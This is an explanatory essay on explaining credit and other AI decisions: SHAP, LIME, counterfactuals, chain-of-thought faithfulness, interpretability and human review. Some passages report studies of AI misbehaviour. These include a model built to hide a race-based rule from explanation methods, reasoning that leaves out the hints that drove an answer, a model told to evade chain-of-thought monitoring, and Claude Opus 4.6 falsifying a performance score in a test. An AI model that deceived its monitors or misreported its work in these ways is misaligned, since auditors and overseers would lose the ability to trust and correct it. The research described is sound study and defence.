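Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from only debt and late payments. The average predicted risk in the reference group is 10%. With this customer's debt alone it is 20%, with the late payments alone 14%, and with both 30%. Debt adds 10 points if it is included first (from 10 to 20) and 16 if it is included second (from 14 to 30), so its Shapley value is the average, 13. Late payments add 4 points if included first and 10 if included second, so their Shapley value is 7. The two values add up to 20, the gap between this customer's risk and the average. With 20 features there are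 more than a million sets of features, so SHAP, the software that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

The 13 points are debt's share of the difference between this customer's score and the reference group's average, and a different group gives a different share. In the toy formula, a feature's contribution to the total is its weight times the difference between the customer's value and the group's average. If the group averages half a late payment a year, this customer's two late payments add 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the total. Against a group of recently refused customers who average three, the same two late payments subtract 0.8, which counts in the customer's favour.

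Without the debt, the model's output would fall by 16 points, from 30% to 14%, not by the 13 points attributed to the debt. Both figures describe the model, and neither establishes whether a customer who really paid off the debt would be less likely to default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that most of them compute associations relative to a reference group, which amount to causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state and that rarely hold.

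The Shapley values also don't show whether the 30% is right. A model that predicts default badly has Shapley values too, and they add up in the same way. They don't establish fairness either. If a model never receives a customer's ethnicity, ethnicity will get no share of the score, even if the postcode acts as a proxy for it.

### A straight line around one customer

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, generates many imaginary customers who resemble the real one and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the closest matches most heavily. This formula is a local surrogate, meaning a readable approximation of the model for cases close to the real customer's. Its weights might show that, for customers like this one, each extra late payment raises the predicted risk by about six points.

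That gives a straight-line approximation of how the model's output changes near this customer. The approximation depends on how far the neighbourhood extends. If the model applies a harsh penalty from the fourth late payment, a sample of customers with one to three late payments won't reveal it. Some of the imaginary customers may also be impossible, with enormous debts and hardly any interest to pay. As with Shapley values, a close fit to the model is not evidence that the model is correct or fair, or that its features cause default.

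### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, such as "with £5,000 less debt you would have been approved". To find one, a program searches for the smallest change to the customer's input that would reverse the decision.

The toy formula put the customer's risk at 25%, against a limit of 20%. Cutting debt from three times earnings to 2.4 times, raising interest cover from four times to five, or having one fewer late payment would each bring the risk below the limit. All three counterfactuals are true, but the customer may be told only one. Which one depends on how the program measures closeness, and Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that it is contentious whether a sensible measure exists.

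A counterfactual is easier to check than a Shapley value, because anyone with access to the model can test it with a single run. But it only describes how the model behaves. A company that sold its best warehouse to cut its debt might get the loan and become more likely to default. A counterfactual can also miss unfairness, because a search limited to things the customer can change won't find that a different postcode would have led to approval.

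Huang and Grote think counterfactuals work fairly well for helping people get a better decision next time, but they are pessimistic about using them to challenge a decision already made. If the bank has recorded somebody else's debt against the customer, a counterfactual about late payments would not alert the customer to the error, though one about debt might. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

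### Explanations that disagree

Most of the famous objections to these methods date from 2020 to 2022. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

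The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One covered 1,000 German loan applicants, and another came from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the German loan data, perhaps because it has 20 features and the COMPAS data has only seven. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

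Some disagreement between the methods is legitimate because they measure different things. Suppose a model adds 15 points of risk for any debt above twice earnings, however far above. For a customer who owes three times their earnings, debt will have a large Shapley value because most of the reference group owes less than twice theirs. LIME may give debt a weight of zero because small changes around three times earnings don't affect the score. Both results are right, but a customer who asks whether debt mattered will get a different answer from each method.

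*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often, with the developer setting how much disagreement to allow. That would spare practitioners some choices between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong about the model. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found that no method was best in every setting and recommended choosing methods by measured accuracy instead of reputation.

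More recent work found the same problem when the explanation method stayed the same but the model changed. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets, kept only the cases on which all five made the same prediction, and compared their SHAP values. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. Models built from decision trees mostly ranked features similarly to one another but differently from logistic regression, the kind of formula in the toy example. On COMPAS, the main reason for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions in a tree-based model and age in logistic regression.

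SHAP may have explained each model correctly, but the result still undermines the habit of treating a model's explanation as the reason a customer is risky. It also affects audits for discrimination, because an auditor might object to one model and pass another that makes the same predictions. On an income dataset, sex was consistently among the top three features in logistic regression but not in the tree-based model, though the two models made identical predictions for the people in question.

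Thackshanaramana suggests comparing the explanations from several models before giving one to anybody. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of four other models 89% of the time when the average correlation between the four was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. A bank usually tries several models before choosing one, so this check would add little work.

### Hiding a biased rule

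A developer can also fool these methods on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited the fact that both methods test a model on made-up records, many of which look unlike real ones. They built a system with a detector to tell the two apart. The system applied a rule that depended on race to records the detector classified as real, and a harmless rule based on something else to the rest. It therefore made racist decisions on real defendants' records while the explanations pointed to the harmless feature. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, but the researchers succeeded with both.

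A bank has little reason to deceive itself this way, but it may buy a score from a vendor with something to hide. An auditor would do better to take real records, change only the race, and see whether the decisions change. The altered records still look real, so the detector would probably miss them.

### What an attribution leaves out

Even when nobody is dishonest, Shapley values are mathematically limited in what they can show. They have to add up to the gap between the customer's score and the average, so if a model uses only debt, debt gets the whole gap, say 20 points. Someone who sees only those 20 points cannot tell whether a little more debt would raise or lower the customer's predicted risk, because debt gets the same 20 points either way.

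Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The method must be complete, so that the features' shares add up to the gap between the output and the baseline. It must also be linear, so that if a model merely adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends on its own effect alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. Now suppose a user tries to infer from the attribution whether the model has some property near this customer, for instance that more debt raises the predicted risk. The sensitivity of this test is the rate at which it detects the property when it is present, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the property is absent. For models as flexible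 as ordinary neural networks, the theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

with both rates taken at their worst over all the models in question. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

The proof shows that every combination of attribution and behaviour near the customer occurs in some model. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's outputs for customers far from this one, and a flexible model can produce any outputs for them.

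A worst-case theorem may not describe the models people train, so the team also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these inferences by changing the feature slightly and rerunning the network. Inferences from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guesses in almost every experiment. LIME and other simple local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not reliably.

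The theorem does not apply to simple formulas like the toy one, where these methods all recover the model's behaviour exactly. For complex models, a straightforward remedy is to change the input and rerun the model. In one of the paper's examples, with ten features and a limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90% of the cases in which a small change in the inputs matters, with no false alarms. A scoring model can complete that many runs quickly. A bank that wants to know whether slightly less debt would help a customer should therefore lower the debt figure and rerun the model, rather than infer the answer from a chart of SHAP values.

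### Why an explanation cannot show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, proved that a decision isn't necessarily mistaken just because a faithful explanation of it looks absurd. For example, a customer who learns that the model lowers its score for stronger companies can't conclude from this that the refusal was a mistake.

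In a loan version of their counterexamples, each company has a strength x between 0 and 1, which is also its true probability of repaying. The bank lends if its model estimates that probability to be above 0.5. The faulty model estimates 2x for companies with strengths up to 0.5 and 2 − 2x for stronger ones, so its estimates rise to a peak and then fall.

A company with a strength of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused a loan. The counterfactual explanation is that it would have been approved at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. The refusal at 0.2 is correct and the approval at 0.26 is the mistake, though the company can fairly object that two such similar businesses should get the same decision. A company at 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8 and a loan, which it should get. A LIME explanation would accurately show that greater strength lowers the model's estimate there, even though the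 model is plainly wrong about that.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this holds in general for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for a simple condition under which the decision stays the same. Even if the customer's intuition is correct, a conflict between it and the explanation shows at most that the model makes an error on some input similar to the customer's. Most models make such errors, so the conflict is weak grounds for overturning a particular decision.

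They argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is evidence that the data was wrong. If one of the two late payments fell within the bank's grace period, the bank can correct the number and run the model again. If the result changes, the bank must either reverse the decision or stop defending its model. Another is relevant evidence that the model did not use, such as the second large buyer.

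The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, so the bank could repeat it 20 times and get 20 models with much the same accuracy. Suppose 14 would refuse this customer and six would approve. Whichever decision is right given the data, at least six of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this customer. Freiesleben and colleagues count this as grounds for reversal, which seems too strong when most of the models refuse. But the disagreement is a reason for somebody to look at the case again, and the SHAP values of the one model in use would not have revealed it.

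### Models that need no explainer

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) drew the more radical conclusion that people should use models they can read instead of explaining ones they can't. Rudin argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would itself be the model, so nobody would need the original, and that any other explanation must be wrong about some cases without its reader knowing which.

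*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with dozens of co-authors, makes a similar argument but puts more emphasis on having experts verify a system's outputs. The argument works well against a second model presented as a stand-in for the first on all inputs, but less well against counterfactuals, which are narrow claims that can be exactly true.

Rudin gives the example of a readable model that uses three rules to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS. A readable model can still be unfair, but some kinds of unfairness are easier to see in it. Anyone who reads these rules can see that they treat young men differently from young women, and can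 object to that without SHAP.

Researchers at INSEAD, a business school, and the University of Antwerp compared readable models with unreadable ones on nearly 100 datasets. For almost 70% of the datasets, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* (2023), a readable model could be used without losing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) also disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate.

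The study's detailed results are less favourable to readable models than that suggests. Across 90 datasets, the best unreadable model beat the best readable one 69% of the time, as measured by the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and the readable model won on some. The most likely way to reconcile the two figures is that "without sacrificing accuracy" allows for a small loss.

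The researchers also counted a model as readable only if it had no more than seven rules, coefficients or decision-tree end points, because they assumed people cannot keep more than that in mind. A loan officer could work with a longer printed scorecard, which might close some of the gap. But the unreadable models did not include gradient-boosted trees, which are popular for credit scoring and often perform best on tables of data, so the true gap could be wider.

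Even so, the study supports a sensible default: build the readable model first, and use an unreadable one only if it is better by enough to matter. The bank can then estimate how many extra mistakes the readable model would make. On 5,000 decisions a year, one percentage point of accuracy is 50 mistakes. If those are small overdrafts, the bank may well accept them in return for a model that its staff can check by hand. If the gap is large, the researchers suggest training a readable model to imitate the unreadable one's predictions, and making decisions with the imitation. On the datasets where unreadable models did better, this recovered some of the lost accuracy on average.

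### When the input is a file of documents

All of those datasets were tables, with one row per case and a fixed set of columns. The language model in the loan case reads accounts, letters and meeting notes, which no seven-rule model can do. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that for generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, an unreadable model may be the only feasible option.

The explanation methods also work less well on text. A customer's file has thousands of words, and it isn't clear whether the features should be words, sentences or facts. Removing single words produces text unlike anything in a real file. When Krishna and colleagues tested a small model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

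Changing the input and running the model again still works. The officer could request the recommendation 50 times with the two late payments in the file and 50 times with them deleted. If the model recommends "decline" in 80% of runs with them and 30% without, the late payments affected its recommendation on this file. If the rate stays at 80%, they probably made little difference, whatever three reasons it stated. The officer has to delete every trace of the late payments, including the apology from the customer's finance director, or the model may still take them into account.

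A bank could also divide the work between the language model and a readable formula. The model would read the file and fill in a table with the number of late payments, the debt and the largest buyer's share of revenue, citing the page for each. The formula would then use the table to produce the recommendation. Staff could check each entry against the file and each step of the arithmetic with a calculator. But the formula would still ignore anything it has no term for, so if the table had no column for newly signed contracts, the second buyer would be left out again.

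## Reasoning that a language model writes down, and attempts to read its internals

An officer who wants to know why a language model returned "decline" can ask it, which nobody can do with a scoring formula. Many current models also write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Both the explanation and the chain of thought are easier to read than a chart of SHAP values, but it is much less clear how faithful they are, meaning how far they report what actually produced the output.

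### Why the account can differ from the cause

When the officer asks why, the model continues a text that already contains "decline", as it did when it wrote the original three reasons. It has access to some traces of the earlier computation, because the network reuses or recomputes its results for the earlier text. But training did little to make the reply an accurate report of that computation, because the judges who chose between responses had no record of it to check them against.

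A language model can describe a different method from the one it used to reach an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, which the network had not used.

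Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to have caused it than reasoning written afterwards, because every token of it feeds into the tokens that follow. But "decline" may already be almost certain once the network has processed the file, in which case the reasoning has little effect on the verdict. The reasoning may also omit other influences, such as the order of two options, and Vardi and Sedoc warn that the model's own explanation will not always reveal them.

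### Hints that go unmentioned

The first clear demonstration came in 2023, when Turpin, Michael and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and added a cue to the prompt that favoured one option. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered average accuracy on 13 tasks by up to 36 percentage points. The models often followed the cue to a wrong answer and wrote out reasoning that supported it. The researchers read 426 explanations of such answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

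The researchers also asked the models about pairs of people of different races, with weak evidence against one of them. The models tended to cite the evidence when it fitted a stereotype and to discount it when the researchers swapped the two people. The models never gave race as a reason in their explanations.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to write out long reasoning, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked exam questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. It did in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

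*Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer open-weight models using a stricter standard. It counted the working as faithful only if the hint appeared there as a reason for the answer, so a mention followed by independent reasoning did not count. Other language models judged the working, but they received only 4,000 characters of each piece. Working often runs to thousands of tokens, so some admissions may have been in the part the judges did not receive.

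*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared models' working with the answers that users see. It covered 12 open-weight models, 498 exam questions and 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. The working and the answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases. The concern is that the working mentions the hint but the answer leaves it out. Newer models were not reliably better. The rate was 23.7% for DeepSeek R1 and 92.5% for its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, though Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rate, 19.6%. The figures are rough because some of the 10,506 answers would probably have been wrong without any hint. They also measure something different from Anthropic's 25% and 39%, so comparing them can't show whether faithfulness has risen or fallen since 2025. They suggest that an officer who can see the working should read it, and not just the three reasons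 at the end.

Meanwhile, the leading closed models have become able to do more without writing down their reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

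Written reasoning will probably keep getting harder to monitor as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better are also better at reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but it too expects monitoring to become harder.

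The results on Astra come from tests in which the model was explicitly told to evade monitoring, an instruction a bank officer doesn't give. The shrinking number of written steps matters more for the bank, because if a model can get from a long file to a verdict in two lines of working, the officer can check only those lines.

### When the model needs the steps

The hint experiments probably understate what written working reveals about harder tasks. Picking the option that a professor favours takes no reasoning, so the working can be about something else. The working for a long calculation is more constrained, because the network passes each token through a fixed number of layers (126 in Llama 3.1 405B) before producing the next token. If a task takes more successive steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Changing one of those results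 will usually change the final answer.

There is some evidence for this in current models. OpenAI found that Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning needed for complex tasks, even when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company has seen no evidence of reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI's earlier study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, concluded that reading a model's written reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, accepted that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour but urged developers not to lose the ability to monitor reasoning through careless design.

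This research is about catching sabotage and cheating, whereas a credit recommendation involves two different tasks. The first is to calculate interest cover from three years of accounts and compare it with a clause in the loan agreement. This takes several steps, so the model probably used the figures it wrote down in later steps. The second is to get from those results to "decline", which may take a single step. The written working is therefore likely to be most informative about the ratios, which the officer could have checked anyway, and least informative about how much each ratio counted towards the recommendation.

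### Checking the reasons on their merits

A mathematician who dreams up a proof can still publish it, because readers check the steps and don't care where they came from. The officer can treat the model's reasons in the same way. Suppose the working includes these three statements, with invented figures:

- Interest cover has fallen to 3.2, below the minimum of 3.5 in clause 14 of the loan agreement.
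- One buyer accounts for 60% of revenue.
- The outlook for the sector is weak.

The officer can check the first reason against two documents. The company earned £1.6 million, and the model divided this by £500,000 of interest. But £100,000 of that interest was a one-off arrangement fee, which clause 14 excludes. The correct ratio is 4.0, which puts the company within its limit, so the reason is wrong. The bank must not give it to the customer, whether the error influenced the verdict or the model only added the ratio afterwards.

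Checking the second statement against the sales ledger takes a few minutes. The statement may be correct for last year but already out of date, since the ledger won't yet include the buyer who signed last week.

Nobody can check the third reason as it stands. It doesn't define the sector, the period or what would count as weak, and a model trained on thousands of gloomy business articles could write it about almost any company. The officer can ask the model for a source. If it gives an industry forecast that the officer can look up, the reason becomes checkable, though the officer still has to decide whether the forecast applies to this customer. If it gives no source, or cites a report that doesn't exist, the officer should cross the reason out.

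A proof's conclusion must be true if every step is valid, but the reasons given for a credit decision can all be correct without settling it. A lender could accept three correct statements about a company that count against it and still renew its credit line. The model's written reasoning may also leave out facts that favour the customer, such as ten years without a missed repayment. And every statement may be true but applied selectively, like the evidence in the stereotype experiment. If the reasoning includes dependence on a single buyer only when the owner has a foreign name, an officer who reads one file at a time cannot notice the pattern.

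So checking can give the bank sound grounds for a refusal, provided the officer judges that the reasons that pass the check are enough. The bank is then relying on those reasons and the officer's judgement, and using the model as a source of suggestions. Checking cannot rule out that something improper produced the suggestion.

### Reading the middle of a computation

The other approach, known as interpretability, is to examine the numbers inside the network while it computes. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced one such method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For any point in the computation, the lens lists words that the model is disposed to use, either immediately or later.

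For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, U, converts the list into a score for each word in the vocabulary. (Strictly, for each token.) The lists in the middle layers have no such ready translation, so the researchers built one:

1. They ran the model on 1,000 prompts and calculated how a tiny change to each number in a middle layer's list would change the final list, both for the same token and for all later ones.
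2. They averaged the results over tokens and prompts, which gave one table, J, for each layer.
3. They took a middle-layer list, h, from a new prompt, multiplied it by J to estimate its typical effect on the final list, and converted the result into word scores.

In symbols, the reading is

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J · h)),

where norm rescales the list and softmax turns scores into probabilities, as in the temperature formula with T = 1. The averaging matters because a calculation from a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to mention a concept with the particular use that the prompt made of it.

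Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the method with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens reading partway through the layers. To test whether the "spider" pattern was a cause of the answer or a by-product, the researchers replaced it with the "ant" pattern in the network's numbers, and the answer changed to "6".

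That is much stronger evidence than anything the model could write about itself. A bank with this kind of access could look for a pattern representing the late payments in the middle layers, swap or remove it, and see whether "decline" became less likely. The method can also reveal what a model leaves out of its text. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score in one of Anthropic's tests, "manipulation" appeared in the readings as it wrote the false figures.

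But the patterns that the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. When the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude identified the language as French but, when asked to continue the passage, wrote fluent Spanish. The information that the text was Spanish evidently reached that task by another route. When the researchers suppressed the lens patterns altogether, Claude's multi-step reasoning collapsed, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A choice between "renew" and "decline" somewhat resembles a multiple-choice question, so a model might reach its verdict without using the patterns that the lens can read.

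The readings are also imperfect. The basic lens handles only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to tokens that corrupt the average and built a version that more reliably finds intermediate steps such as "spider".

A second method uses language models to translate a model's internal numbers into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a list of these numbers and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description carries more information about the numbers. The descriptions revealed traits that the model had inferred about a user, such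 as gender or occupation. A lender would want to know if a model had inferred a borrower's gender from a file that never stated it. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description may still contain errors. An inferred trait also may not have influenced the verdict.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) warns against assuming, as much of this work does, that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the network's numbers. Hewitt found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. A pattern labelled "late payments" might likewise have a different effect at another strength, so a bank would need to test the label over a range of strengths before relying on it.

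### How far people can understand single neurons

Language models also contain millions of small units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the list, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the list. Most researchers had given up on interpreting neurons individually because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, OpenAI researchers could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by their most generous measure.

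Late in 2026, several researchers argued that this pessimism was mistaken. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses are included.

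In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy contrast, but the model would have failed with a vague or wrong description. The study also found that some neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things.

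In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in a small Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were still spread across many neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

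### From understood neurons to one recommendation

These findings weaken the old claim that a neural network is an unreadable tangle, but they do not yet let anyone certify the "decline" on this customer's file, partly because too many neurons are involved. Tigges and colleagues found that their model could do without the weakest 92% of its neuron activity on each token with a small loss of accuracy. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same loss of accuracy in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Across the Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. At the higher count, reading one neuron's description every second would take more than three days for a single token, which is far less than 13,000 years but still too long for reviewing a loan.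 If 3% of those neurons could not be explained, in line with Cammarata's estimate for a different model, more than 8,000 would be unexplained on every token.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built software that traces which neurons mattered most to a particular output. The trace leaves out weaker neurons. Discarding them barely changes a model's predictions on average, but they could still change a close verdict, such as one balanced at 60 to 40. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that much of the research deals with the prediction of one token after a short prompt. The credit recommendation, by contrast, follows a long file and perhaps pages of working.

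To certify the recommendation, someone would have to show that the late payments and the margins influenced it to a proper degree, and that nothing improper influenced it. Finding a neuron for late payments helps a little with the first task, which also requires a standard for the proper degree of influence. That standard has to come from the bank's credit policy. Ruling out improper influences requires a nearly complete account of everything else in the network.

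Some leading research teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand fully how networks work, but now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. A tool can help detect such misbehaviour without explaining the whole model, because one clear sign of deception is enough to start an investigation. Finding no such sign is much weaker evidence that a recommendation is sound.

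### Who can look inside

The developer of a closed-weight model can use all these methods on it. A bank or agency that buys access usually can't, because most of the methods need the weights and the numbers computed from them. Orgad and colleagues note that worries about powerful proprietary models motivate much of the research, yet outsiders can apply it only to open ones. Buyers may not even receive the model's written reasoning, since some vendors have given customers a summary instead. A bank that plans to check the reasoning should ask whether it will receive the original or a summary.

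A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has more options. Anthropic has published code for the Jacobian lens, and the public website Neuronpedia demonstrates it on open-weight models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could help an auditor discover hidden behaviour in models given further training, which would be useful to a bank that had fine-tuned its own. The bank would need specialists to do this work and to turn the results into something a loan officer can use. Orgad and colleagues give "Layers 7 and 9 interact" as an example of a typical finding, which would not help a loan officer decide whether to renew a credit line.

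Developers do examine their own models before release, but they look for other things. In its audits, Anthropic checks whether Claude falsifies data or behaves differently when it is being tested, not whether a borrower's postcode affects a verdict under one bank's lending policy. A large customer could negotiate a contract under which it supplies disguised credit files and the developer looks for signs of gender or ethnicity inside the model as it processes them. Without such an arrangement, the bank has only the text it receives and what it can learn by changing the file and asking again.

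## What explanations and human review do to decisions

Most organisations deal with opacity by showing a member of staff an explanation and letting that person decide. The bank, for example, could require its officer to read the model's three reasons and then confirm or overrule "decline". Even if the reasons are faithful, this review protects the customer only if it helps officers reject wrong advice. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation when one could have done better without it. Researchers measure it by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing their decisions with the right answers.

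### Clinicians advised by a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's ratings. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also received an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

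The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reported the results as changes from a baseline accuracy of 73%, which gives the following:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 76% (+2.9 points) | 77% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 62% (−11.3 points) | 64% (−9.1 points) |

Without explanations, the harm from biased advice was about four times as large as the benefit from sound advice. Explanations did not significantly reduce that harm. The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as those showing low bone density. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the ratings.

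The clinicians were answering a web survey, with no patient at risk, and many may not have known how to read a heat map. A sentence such as "rated high because the patient is over 80" might have worked better. Still, the result shows that a trained professional can follow a model even when an explanation accurately reveals its mistake.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

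### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have improved their results. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

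People alone were right 82% of the time on the beer reviews, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. With the words behind the AI's answer highlighted as well, their accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The book reviews were a partial exception, since one type of explanation improved accuracy there by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

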